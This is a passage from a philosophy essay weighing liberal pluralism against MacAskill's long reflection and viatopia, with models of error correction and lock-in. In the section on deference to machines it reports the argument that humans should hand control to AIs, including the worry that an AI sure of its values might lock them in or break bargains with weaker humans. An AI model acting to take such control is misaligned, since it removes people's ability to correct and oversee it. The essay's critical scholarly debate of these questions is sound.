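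5. Anyone who has beliefs is therefore committed to both.

Talisse (2010), in *Saving Pragmatist Democratic Theory (from Itself)*, supports the early steps with two observations. Nobody can sincerely think "I believe that it's raining, but it's not", because recognising that a belief is false normally ends it. People also can't just decide to believe that Talisse has exactly 27 dollars in his left pocket; they need some reason to think it is true. He concludes that believers necessarily aim at truth and try to respond to reasons. From this he derives free speech, courts, regular elections and public schools that teach the habits of inquiry.

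Misak's argument derives a lot from the nature of belief, and its step to elections is the weakest. *Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* describes a hypothetical king, Philo, who gives his subjects every liberal freedom except the vote. He debates each decision with them, explains his reasons and changes his mind when they have better arguments. Philo takes other people's experience as seriously as Misak could ask, so her argument gives him no reason to step down. Popper could give Philo's subjects a reason to want the vote, since they have no peaceful remedy if Philo or his heir stops listening. But that reason depends on how rulers tend to use power, which a theory of belief cannot establish.

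Free discussion follows from the nature of belief more plausibly than elections do, but it is not obvious that people who rely on revelation or authority must accept even free discussion. The political theorist Matthew Festenstein raised this objection to Talisse, imagining a fundamentalist who accepts her religious source as authoritative without relying on the reasons others offer for it. Talisse replied that fundamentalists are often eager to give reasons, and that people who believe things without thinking they have reasons for them are rare and plausibly "in the grip of some kind of psychosis".

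He is probably right that most believers think they have reasons, but those reasons need not favour free discussion. *Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* cites Michael Bacon's example of fundamentalists who think debating unbelievers is dangerous because it might lead them away from the truth. They avoid discussion because they care about truth. Judges similarly forbid jurors to read newspaper reports about a trial because they think some information is more likely to mislead than help.

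Deutsch has a better reply to people who rely on authority. He imagines a Catholic who hears from a hobo, and then from an archbishop, that the pope has infallibly declared that there is no force of gravity. The Church does not teach that either of them is infallible. Even if the Catholic hears the pope himself, he may have misread the requirements for an infallible declaration or mistranslated the Latin. In Deutsch's story, he has wandered into a dress rehearsal where the pope is reading a deliberately absurd placeholder text. He realizes this because the text is absurd, so he has to use his own reason before deciding whether to defer.

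The story shows that believers can misjudge any authority, which gives them a reason to permit some criticism. Deutsch notes that the sages of ancient Judaism developed a tradition of critical discussion because they believed the Bible was infallible. Similarly, Mill observed that even the Catholic Church listened to a "devil's advocate" before declaring anyone a saint. But people can argue for centuries about what scripture means, or who counts as a saint, without letting anyone deny that scripture is true. The Peircean argument may therefore commit believers to some openness, but much less than a liberal constitution requires.

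*Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* proposes a defense of liberal freedoms that doesn't assume beliefs aim at truth. Everyone has aims, and other people's experience helps in choosing and achieving them, so everyone has a reason to support the free exchange of ideas. This gives a theocrat good reason to listen to doctors and farmers. But if his main aim is to keep his people faithful, he may expect missionaries from other religions to defeat it. The paper points out that people can let their opponents speak without debating them, but the theocrat thinks that letting missionaries speak is what puts his people at risk.

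### A model of correction

A simple model shows how much doubt it takes to make openness the better choice. Suppose a society can either fix its present values or leave them open. Let *q* be the chance that its values are right, *c* the chance that an open society corrects them if they are wrong, and *d* the chance that it loses them if they are right. A society that fixes its values ends up with the right ones with probability *q*. An open society does so with probability *q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)*c*. Openness does better when (1 − *q*)*c* is greater than *qd*, which means *q* is less than *c*/(*c* + *d*). The numbers in the table are illustrative.

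| | *q* | *c* | *d* | Right if fixed | Right if open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerable doubt | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 60% | 74% |
| High confidence, weaker correction | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 90% | 84% |
| A ban on slavery | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 99.9% | 99.0% |

When there is considerable doubt, openness gains 20 percentage points by correcting wrong values and loses 6 by abandoning right ones. When confidence is high and correction is weaker, it gains 3 and loses 9. The last row shows why a liberal who favours openness in general might still want to entrench a ban on slavery. She is almost sure that slavery is wrong, so even a small chance of its return outweighs the chance that the ban is a mistake.

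Liberals need *c* to be high and *d* to be low, and Goldstein and Salib offer some reason to expect this. Someone who retreats to the desert to protect his moral views from criticism may die without passing them on, while a preacher who wants to spread his views has to talk to people who might change his mind. Views that spread have therefore usually met some opposition. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this favours moral progress only if open exchange tends towards truth and not merely towards ideas that are good at spreading. That condition may not hold, because false doctrines can also attract followers, and Hanson and Carlsmith both give reasons to fear that competition selects for something other than goodness.

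An open society can also lose correct values suddenly, if voters elect rulers who then abolish elections. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without democrats* points out that Popper's definition of democracy doesn't help with that problem.

The model covers a single period, but open-ended pluralism is meant to continue over many. If *c* and *d* stay the same in every period, the chance that an open society is right approaches *c*/(*c* + *d*), whatever values it starts with. With *c* at 0.3 and *d* at 0.1, that limit is 75%, however long the society lasts. Reducing *d* to 0.01 would raise it to 97%. A longer contest therefore brings people closer to the truth only up to a limit, which depends on how often their institutions correct errors compared with how often they lose what they have got right.

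### Certainty and the meaning of error

For someone certain that his values are right, *q* is 1, and openness can only do harm. He may accept liberal rules for the sake of peace, but the prospect of correction gives him no reason to. Mill says he does not object to feeling sure, only to deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side. The believer will reply that those people's souls are at stake and that the other side is false.

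A liberal can ask the believer how he came to be so sure. Deutsch argues that most people who believe something on faith must believe falsehoods, because the faiths contradict one another. Suppose ten groups are each 90% sure of their own doctrine, and any two of the doctrines conflict. At most one group is right, so at least nine are confident in something false. A believer who has no better evidence than the other nine groups should become much less confident. But if he thinks God has given his group better evidence, he will think the comparison is misleading.

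Even if he had considerable doubt, he might not favour openness, because *c* and *d* depend on what counts as an error. Most Americans have come to accept same-sex marriage over the past few decades. A liberal sees this as the correction of a mistake, while a traditional believer may see it as the loss of a right value. Suppose such changes lead the liberal to set *c* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.1, and the believer to set *c* at 0.1 and *d* at 0.5. If both think there is a 60% chance that their present values are right, the liberal calculates that openness would raise her chance of ending up right to 74%, while the believer calculates that it would lower his to 34%.

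The theocrat admits as readily as the liberal that his values could be wrong, but he doesn't share her trust that open criticism will improve people's values. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper expected the people and institutions of an open society to share the critical spirit of natural science. But two chemists can often agree before an experiment on which result would count against a theory, while a liberal and a theocrat may have no such agreement about marriage. A theocrat who regards the critical spirit as a temptation will also not accept it as a way to settle their disagreement.

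Deutsch is right that the idea of error implies a truth to miss. That gives people a reason to want a reliable method of finding it, but does not establish which method is reliable. Popper's practical test avoids some of the difficulty, because people with different moral theories may all want to remove the same ruler. They will still disagree about some rulers, such as one whom some consider a wise reformer and others a heretic.

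### Standards that both sides share

A liberal and a theocrat share some standards. Both usually think that famine is bad and that it is a mistake to believe false reports about the harvest. If a ruler makes farmers plant according to a sacred calendar and the crops fail, critics who can publicise the failure will help people of every faith. Some moral disputes also depend partly on facts that can be checked. Defenders of slavery often claimed that freed people could not support themselves, and anyone could test that claim by looking at how people who had been freed were living.

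These standards don't help when people disagree about facts that nobody can observe. The preacher who would use force to save his neighbours from hell also accepts that suffering is bad, but no election result will persuade him that he is wrong about hell. People can also rank shared standards differently. A monk may fast even though he thinks hunger is bad, because he thinks devotion matters more.

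Shared standards can therefore justify part of a liberal order, namely open reporting of famines, epidemics and corruption, and some peaceful way to remove the rulers responsible. A theocrat could accept this much, by letting a council of clerics dismiss incompetent rulers, for example, and still forbid anyone to deny the faith. To defend the freedom to deny it, a liberal has to argue that the faith may be false and that open criticism is more likely to expose a false faith than to destroy a true one.

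Someone undecided between liberalism and theocracy, though, has good reason to prefer amendable liberal rules if she expects to learn from the argument, even though she can't yet say which side is wrong. Those rules let the argument continue, because a theocrat can win converts and eventually change the law, while theocratic rules would not give a liberal the same chance.

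## How the long reflection fares on the same charge

Supporters of the long reflection also want the argument between rival values to continue, at least until one side wins. They need rules to protect that argument, and a critic can charge those rules, like liberal ones, with locking in their own values. The rules also have to stop people from acting on their conclusions too early, so in some respects they have to be stricter than liberal rules.

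### What a reflection has to fix

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects two early interviews in which MacAskill described the idea more concretely than he did later. He pictured perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, with the risk of extinction close to zero and far more intelligence and technology than anyone has now. Meanwhile, they would do almost nothing to settle other stars. He thought 10,000 years was no more excessive than a few minutes of thought before choosing a career, because civilisation might last for billions of years.

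Somebody would have to decide who takes part. If AIs and copies of uploaded minds can take part, whoever can afford the most copies could dominate the debate, as with Goldstein and Salib's AI voters. Excluding them would leave out what may become most of the world's thinking beings. And unless people come to live far longer, 10,000 years would span about 400 generations, so almost everyone involved would have been born into rules they never agreed to.

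The rules also affect which arguments count. MacAskill wanted to lock in as little as possible and avoid committing to any one moral method. He thought people should commit only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as higher intelligence, more knowledge of the world, greater empathy, more time and more cooperation. His 2026 essay for Forethought, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, develops this into a list of "societal primary goods", which would help a society whatever future its members wanted. They include material abundance, technological capability and gains from trade. MacAskill modelled the list on Rawls's primary goods, so it is open to Nagel's objection to Rawls. Abundance and technology are of little use to people who think a simple life is best, and some of them would regard artificially raised intelligence as a temptation to pride.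 The third premise, that the rules express contested values, is about as true of the long reflection as of liberalism.

The ban on expansion is the most demanding rule. A church might believe that God has commanded it to carry the faith to other worlds. Under liberal rules it could raise the money, buy a ship and go, but during a long reflection it would have to wait, possibly for thousands of years, because other people think its doctrine might be false. In this respect the reflection excludes a community that open-ended pluralism would leave alone.

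The EA Forum entry on the long reflection reports a further difficulty, credited to Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson. To remove almost all existential risk, humanity would probably have to make large, irreversible decisions about space, global government and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions it was supposed to postpone until after the reflection. A defender can reply that some irreversible decisions commit people to much less than others. For example, a treaty against engineered plagues leaves open what to do with the galaxies. But a world authority able to keep every serious risk near zero for millennia would be a very large commitment, and people would have to make it before the reflection began.

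### Hanson's objections

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) objects both to what starting a long reflection would require and to what might stop it from ending. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an EA Forum discussion, reproduces the main passages.

Hanson's first point is that irreversible change is ordinary. People make many small, correlated choices, and within a few decades these add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo. When millions of families leave their farms for the cities, for example, no one decides to end village life, but their grandchildren can't easily bring it back. He argues that preventing all such change for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and that this coordination would deserve the name "world government".

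This argument works well against a ban on every change that is hard to reverse. But MacAskill mainly wants to postpone locking in values and settling space, and Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. The amount of force needed depends heavily on how long the postponement lasts. Suppose a thousand groups could launch a settlement ship, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of evading the ban. The chance that no group evades it is about 90% over one year, 37% over ten years, and two in a billion over two centuries. A reflection lasting centuries would therefore need a police force that almost never fails anywhere, while one lasting a year could work with much weaker enforcement.

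Hanson also argues that a long reflection might never end. People who grew up in a static world of debate would get used to it, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could veto the change, and it could continue forever. Hanson's claim that people would come to prefer such a world is a guess about psychology, like Jacob Williams's claim that liberal laws teach people to value choice, and has no more evidence behind it. One commenter objected that most of human history was extremely static compared with the last two centuries, so people may be well adapted to a world without much change. But this makes the danger Hanson describes more plausible, because people who are comfortable in a static world have little reason to leave it.

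The same commenter thought that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction, or than a future in which economic pressure reshaped minds until little of human value was left. Hanson replied that he would prefer an unregulated "Age of Em", the economy of emulated human brains described in his book of that name. He also doubted that the constraints people chose after a long reflection would improve matters. Other readers concluded that he simply has different values from theirs. If so, the dispute over whether to hold a reflection is itself about values, which a reflection is meant to settle.

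### Growth, debate and deference to machines

Goldstein and Salib consider three interpretations of what a long reflection would require. On the first, society stops changing while it thinks. An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes almost 370 times larger in 200 years, which transforms how people live. To prepare for that transformation, a 200-year reflection would have to prevent it, so Goldstein and Salib suspect that the reflection would need bans on AI development and space settlement.

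MacAskill has a partial answer, because he imagined the reflection starting after much of the growth, when people would already have far greater technology than exists today. Growth of 3% a year also cannot continue for anything like 10,000 years, since it would multiply the economy by about 10¹²⁸, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any civilisation that lasts that long will spend most of its history growing slowly, whether or not it is reflecting. The objection is much stronger against a reflection that starts soon, while growth is still fast, which is when MacAskill now expects the most important decisions to come.

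On the second interpretation, liberal society is already holding a long reflection. Voters and consumers have spent centuries revising their views of what is valuable, and Goldstein and Salib can't see what new process anyone is proposing. What's new is that people would have to reflect before taking certain steps. One such step is allocating property in space, where the two sides disagree. Goldstein and Salib think this property works best in clear, medium-sized holdings, even if they go to whoever arrives first, because trade will then move resources to the people who value them most. In their interview with Forethought, they suggested that auctions might work better than egalitarian schemes. MacAskill fears that whoever arrives first could keep the resources indefinitely, so he has reason to make everyone wait before anybody allocates them. Unlike liberal debate, a long reflection would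 delay such decisions until it reached a conclusion, and it would need the power to enforce the delay.

In the third interpretation, a superintelligent AI reflects on humanity's behalf, and might do the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour. But its conclusions might differ greatly from what people believe. Society could force everyone to obey them, which would be illiberal, or let the AI argue for them in public like anyone else. Goldstein and Salib suspect that in the second case the AI would persuade few people and the exercise would have little effect.

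MacAskill took the liberal option in one of the interviews that MichaelA quotes. He said that telling AIs to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do", though he has some sympathy for the idea that there are moral truths to find. He preferred AIs that supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people make the judgements. He accepted that people might gradually hand over more of the decisions over a very long time.

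In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends going further. He agrees with Goldstein and Salib that people would often ignore good moral advice. He expects that most people wouldn't care much if a superintelligence told them that the suffering of wild animals was extremely important. Goldstein and Salib conclude that an AI adviser might change little, whereas he concludes that people should not keep the final say over the most important decisions. He guesses that a future shaped by no particular moral view would have less than 10% of the value of a good compromise between reasonable views, and that such a compromise would have less than 10% of the value of a future based on the correct view. Together, these guesses imply that a future shaped by no particular moral view would have less than 1% of the value of one based on the correct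 view.

He would hand over control to AIs only if people had strong evidence that they were not secretly pursuing other goals, were good at philosophy, and had made good decisions when less was at stake, such as in running a company. The AIs would also have to be willing to revise their values, "absent some strong reason to think they stumbled across the correct set". Under this exception, an AI that was convinced it had found the right values could make them permanent. Mill's objection to censors applies to such an AI too, because its confidence would protect its beliefs from criticism that might expose a mistake.

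Bentham's Bulldog also argues that liberal principles lead to this outcome anyway. If digital minds deserve political rights and vastly outnumber humans, they will make nearly all the decisions in any fair democracy. Goldstein and Salib would rather extend the vote to AIs that have their own values than defer to AIs wholesale, but they also consider capping the AIs' share of the vote as a safeguard. Bentham's Bulldog would see a cap as denying most of the population an equal voice. He offers a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AIs decide what happens elsewhere. Because the two groups would have different values, humans would need some assurance that the much more powerful AIs would keep to the bargain.

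Forethought interviewed him about whether people should be able to take control back from AIs after handing it over. If they can, they remain the final judges and may reverse the handover as soon as the AIs reach a conclusion they dislike. If they can't, they have staked the future on their ability to recognise a good moral philosopher. Another problem raised in the interview is that people may be unable to evaluate philosophy beyond their own level.

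### The numerical objection to viatopia

The long reflection is one version of MacAskill's viatopia. Goldstein and Salib object to viatopia with the example of a well-meaning coup. The coup has a 20% chance of success, which gives it an expected value of 10% of the physical maximum, while liberalism is certain to achieve 45%. Only the coup could produce a viatopia, so they are unsure which path a supporter of viatopia should choose.

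The example reveals a gap in MacAskill's theory more than a mistake in his definition. His threshold in the Forethought essay, half the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, sorts societies into two groups. It doesn't imply that anyone should maximise the chance of getting into the better group, and a society about to attempt the coup would be much further below the threshold than a liberal one. A person who treats the threshold as a target might still choose the coup, and MacAskill invites that reading when he calls viatopia a "north star". He needs a rule for choosing between societies that fall short. If he ranks them by expected value, as his definition suggests, he will choose the liberal path for the same reason Goldstein and Salib do.

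The 45% society might even qualify as a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib measure value against what is physically possible, but MacAskill's benchmark is an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. That outcome could fall short of the physical maximum. If it were worth 90% of the maximum, a society worth 45% would be worth half the benchmark, which is enough to qualify.

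MacAskill also counts a society's whole history as part of its outcome. He notes that someone could therefore hold that no future created by a dictator's seizure of power is near-best, however kindly the dictator rules. MacAskill doesn't require anyone to accept this view.

Goldstein and Salib's own position depends on the figures too. They chose 45% as an example of the value of permanent liberal institutions. In another Forethought essay, MacAskill writes that if humanity survives this century, he expects a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible ones. He was not estimating the value of permanent liberal institutions, but suppose the right figure for them were 8%. A rule of choosing the institutions with the highest expected value would then favour the coup, at 10%. Goldstein and Salib would presumably answer that the coup's figures are not credible, because failure is counted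 as worth nothing when a failed or corrupted coup could be far worse than that. If failure were worth minus 10% of the maximum, the coup's expected value would fall to 2%. This reply is sensible, but it defends democracy with an estimate about coups and doesn't appeal to any right of citizens not to live under one.

### A waystation, possibly a short one

MacAskill would say that these criticisms treat viatopia too much like a destination. He compares viatopia to the education of a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do, and to high ground that lost hikers climb to look around. He also objects to what he calls protopianism, solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which he associates with Popper's "piecemeal engineering". He argues that people can't use it to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. Goldstein and Salib,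 who favour reasoning at the margin, need an answer to this. They can say that voters weigh such choices all the time, but voters usually have some experience of the results.

A viatopia could be liberal. MacAskill mentions Nozick's framework of voluntary communities as one possible version and his own morally exploratory world as another. A reader of the essay asked whether society should aim for viatopia "all the way down", so that it never settles on a final answer and always stays able to improve. That would be very close to open-ended pluralism. MacAskill, however, intends viatopia as a waystation to somewhere else, though people might stay in it for a long time.

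The reflection might also be brief. MacAskill now thinks it unwise to build a long duration into the idea, since superintelligence could speed up the thinking. A short reflection is much easier to enforce and interferes less with growth. An economy growing at 3% a year becomes only 16% larger in five years, though AI might make it grow far faster. But a reflection can be short only if machines do most of the thinking. Its supporters then have to say how far people must defer to the machines' conclusions, which is the problem in Goldstein and Salib's third case. People who insist on thinking everything through for themselves avoid that problem, but they need the centuries that made the first case so unattractive.

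### Temporary commitments

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) proposes starting small. The country that leads in AI might pause its most advanced development for one month. Its leaders could then extend the pause by another month, and later by several. Once AI had reached human level, the leading country could also invite representatives from every country to spend a month writing a constitution for the world that followed, covering matters such as the rights of AIs and the ownership of space. If they needed longer, they could adopt a constitution that lasted only a year and then renegotiate it. The reflection would continue for as long as people found it useful, whether for months or thousands of years.

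The proposal avoids two of the problems with a reflection planned to last for centuries. Its constitution lapses after a year unless extended, so nobody has to agree now to a thousand-year pause or bind later generations to one. The people who decide on each extension will know more than the people who began, and they can end the reflection if it is going badly.

MacAskill presents bootstrapping, a series of ever-longer temporary constitutions, as the positive version of lock-in escape velocity, the process by which rulers turn a short hold on power into a permanent one. Jacob Watts, a commenter, replied that such a series looks like a gradual slide into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. He also thought the two cases differed, because rulers who entrench themselves have the same aim throughout, while people who are deliberating may change their minds, so there is less reason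 to expect each period to produce a longer one.

Whether temporary commitments stay temporary depends on how each renewal affects the chance of the next. Suppose a one-year constitution has a 10% chance of lapsing at each renewal. It will almost certainly lapse eventually, and has only about a 0.5% chance of surviving fifty renewals. Now suppose people get used to it, as Hanson fears, so that the chance of lapsing halves after every renewal, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The constitution then has about an 81% chance of never lapsing, even though each vote extends it by only a year.

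The voting rule also matters. If the constitution continues unless two-thirds vote to end it, a minority of just over a third can keep it going, which is Hanson's veto. If it lapses unless two-thirds vote to renew it, a minority of the same size can end it, perhaps because its members want to reach the stars before their rivals. The second rule protects better against lock-in but makes the reflection much more fragile. A simple majority rule would avoid both vetoes, but it would let a bare majority end the reflection whenever its members liked the current state of the argument.

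Commitments of this kind are safer if people other than the current rulers decide whether to renew them, and if each term is no longer than the last. But MacAskill wants to allow longer terms when people judge that they need them. He hopes that a society wise enough to reflect a little will see the need to reflect more. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, argues that if careful, modest and altruistic people control the future, they will already have avoided most of the worst outcomes. The greater danger is that such people never get control, and a plan that depends on wise decision-makers helps least in that case.

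### Whether people agree on what better reflection is

Even wise people might not agree on how to reflect. MacAskill wants deliberation in a viatopia to let better arguments win over time. Dai, who had once imagined a reflection lasting thousands or millions of years, objects that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI may make things worse. He sees no way forward without a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical questions can be answered. The breakthrough would have to identify the right way to deliberate about values and be convincing enough for everyone to accept it.

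Dai supports this by describing how philosophical arguments branch. Each argument has several possible objections, and each objection has several possible replies. With three responses to every step, ten rounds produce about 59,000 lines of argument and twenty rounds produce about 3.5 billion. Nobody can follow them all, so people use judgement to choose which to pursue. Philosophers who have read the same literature on a problem often still reach different conclusions. AI could explore many more branches, but Dai suspects that it will be worse at philosophy than at fields where feedback is fast and easy to get, and that it may learn to produce arguments that merely sound convincing. He also thinks people often adopt moral views to gain status but are reluctant to admit it, so a debate could go wrong in ways that nobody is willing to discuss.

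He may be asking for too much. Scientists have made progress without agreeing on a theory of scientific method, and people have changed their minds about slavery without solving metaphilosophy. But scientists can run experiments, and politics and war, as well as argument, did much to end slavery. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far.

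Dai's doubt affects liberals too, because their hope of correcting moral errors depends on better ideas tending to win. But the doubt does less damage to their institutions. An election can remove a government even if the voters disagree about what counts as a good argument, and two people can trade without settling whose values are right. In a long reflection, somebody eventually has to declare the answer good enough to act on. If people disagree about what good reflection is, they will disagree about whether the answer is good enough, and the losers may think the method was biased against them from the start.

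### The two positions compared

The table applies the five criteria for lock-in, along with questions about who decides, whom the arrangement excludes and what ends it. It separates the reflection from a settlement that might follow, because the two could lock in very different things.

| | During the long reflection | A permanent settlement afterwards | Open-ended pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it fixes | Second-order rules, including limits on expansion and irreversible acts | First-order values, or a division of resources between them | Second-order rules about competing, persuading, leaving and governing |
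| Coverage | Everyone able to settle space or lock in values | Everywhere humanity goes | Everywhere humanity goes, with weaker rules at wider levels |
| Likely duration | From months to a million years | Possibly as long as civilisation lasts | No planned end |
| Cost of reversal | Low at first, but higher if people get used to it | Close to prohibitive | High if people can amend the rules, close to prohibitive if AI guards them |
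| What sustains it | Agreement, and force against people who won't wait | Agreement at first, perhaps force later | Divided power and continuing support, perhaps with force |
| Who decides | The participants, and whoever judges that they have finished | The generation that makes the settlement | Voters, owners and communities, one decision at a time |
| Whom it excludes | People who want to act on their values in space now | Later people who reject the settlement | Would-be rulers, communities that keep adults by force, and futures that need a binding settlement |
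| What ends it | A decision to act, or a failure to renew | Nothing, if it works as intended | Amendment, collapse or conquest |

The long reflection fixes its rules for a time and may then fix an answer. Open-ended pluralism never fixes an answer, but its rules have no end date. A critic who objects mainly to permanent rules should therefore prefer a reflection with a real end date, at least while it lasts, while one who objects mainly to permanent answers should prefer pluralism.

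People with illiberal values could reasonably prefer either pluralism or the long reflection. The elders of a closed village may prefer pluralism, which lets them live by their beliefs now, though it never lets those beliefs govern everyone. A theocrat who is sure that honest inquiry will confirm his faith may prefer the reflection, because it offers him a final victory that liberal rules would never allow. But if his faith lost and the settlement was permanent, his descendants could never reopen the question, whereas under pluralism they could keep seeking converts.

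The chance of a final answer is worth something only if the answer is likely to be right. In one example from the earlier model of error correction, an open society was right 75% of the time in the long run, so a settlement would have to be more than 75% likely to be right to do better. People who had just agreed after centuries of debate would probably feel much surer than that, but their agreement might have come from growing up under the same rules and hearing the same arguments. They could test this by leaving some communities outside the debate and seeing whether they reached the same view, although that would mean giving up some control over who reflects and how.

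Ord and MacAskill don't insist on a single answer, and MacAskill once floated the idea of giving each of 10 billion people an equal share of the universe and letting them trade. He doubted this was the best approach, because if there is a correct moral view, many owners might miss it. Such a division could contain as many ways of life as Goldstein and Salib's liberal galaxy. But it would still fix who owned what at the start, and if its makers wanted it to last, they would need something to enforce it after they were gone. The reflection would then end in permanent second-order rules, and the critic could make the original charge against those rules.
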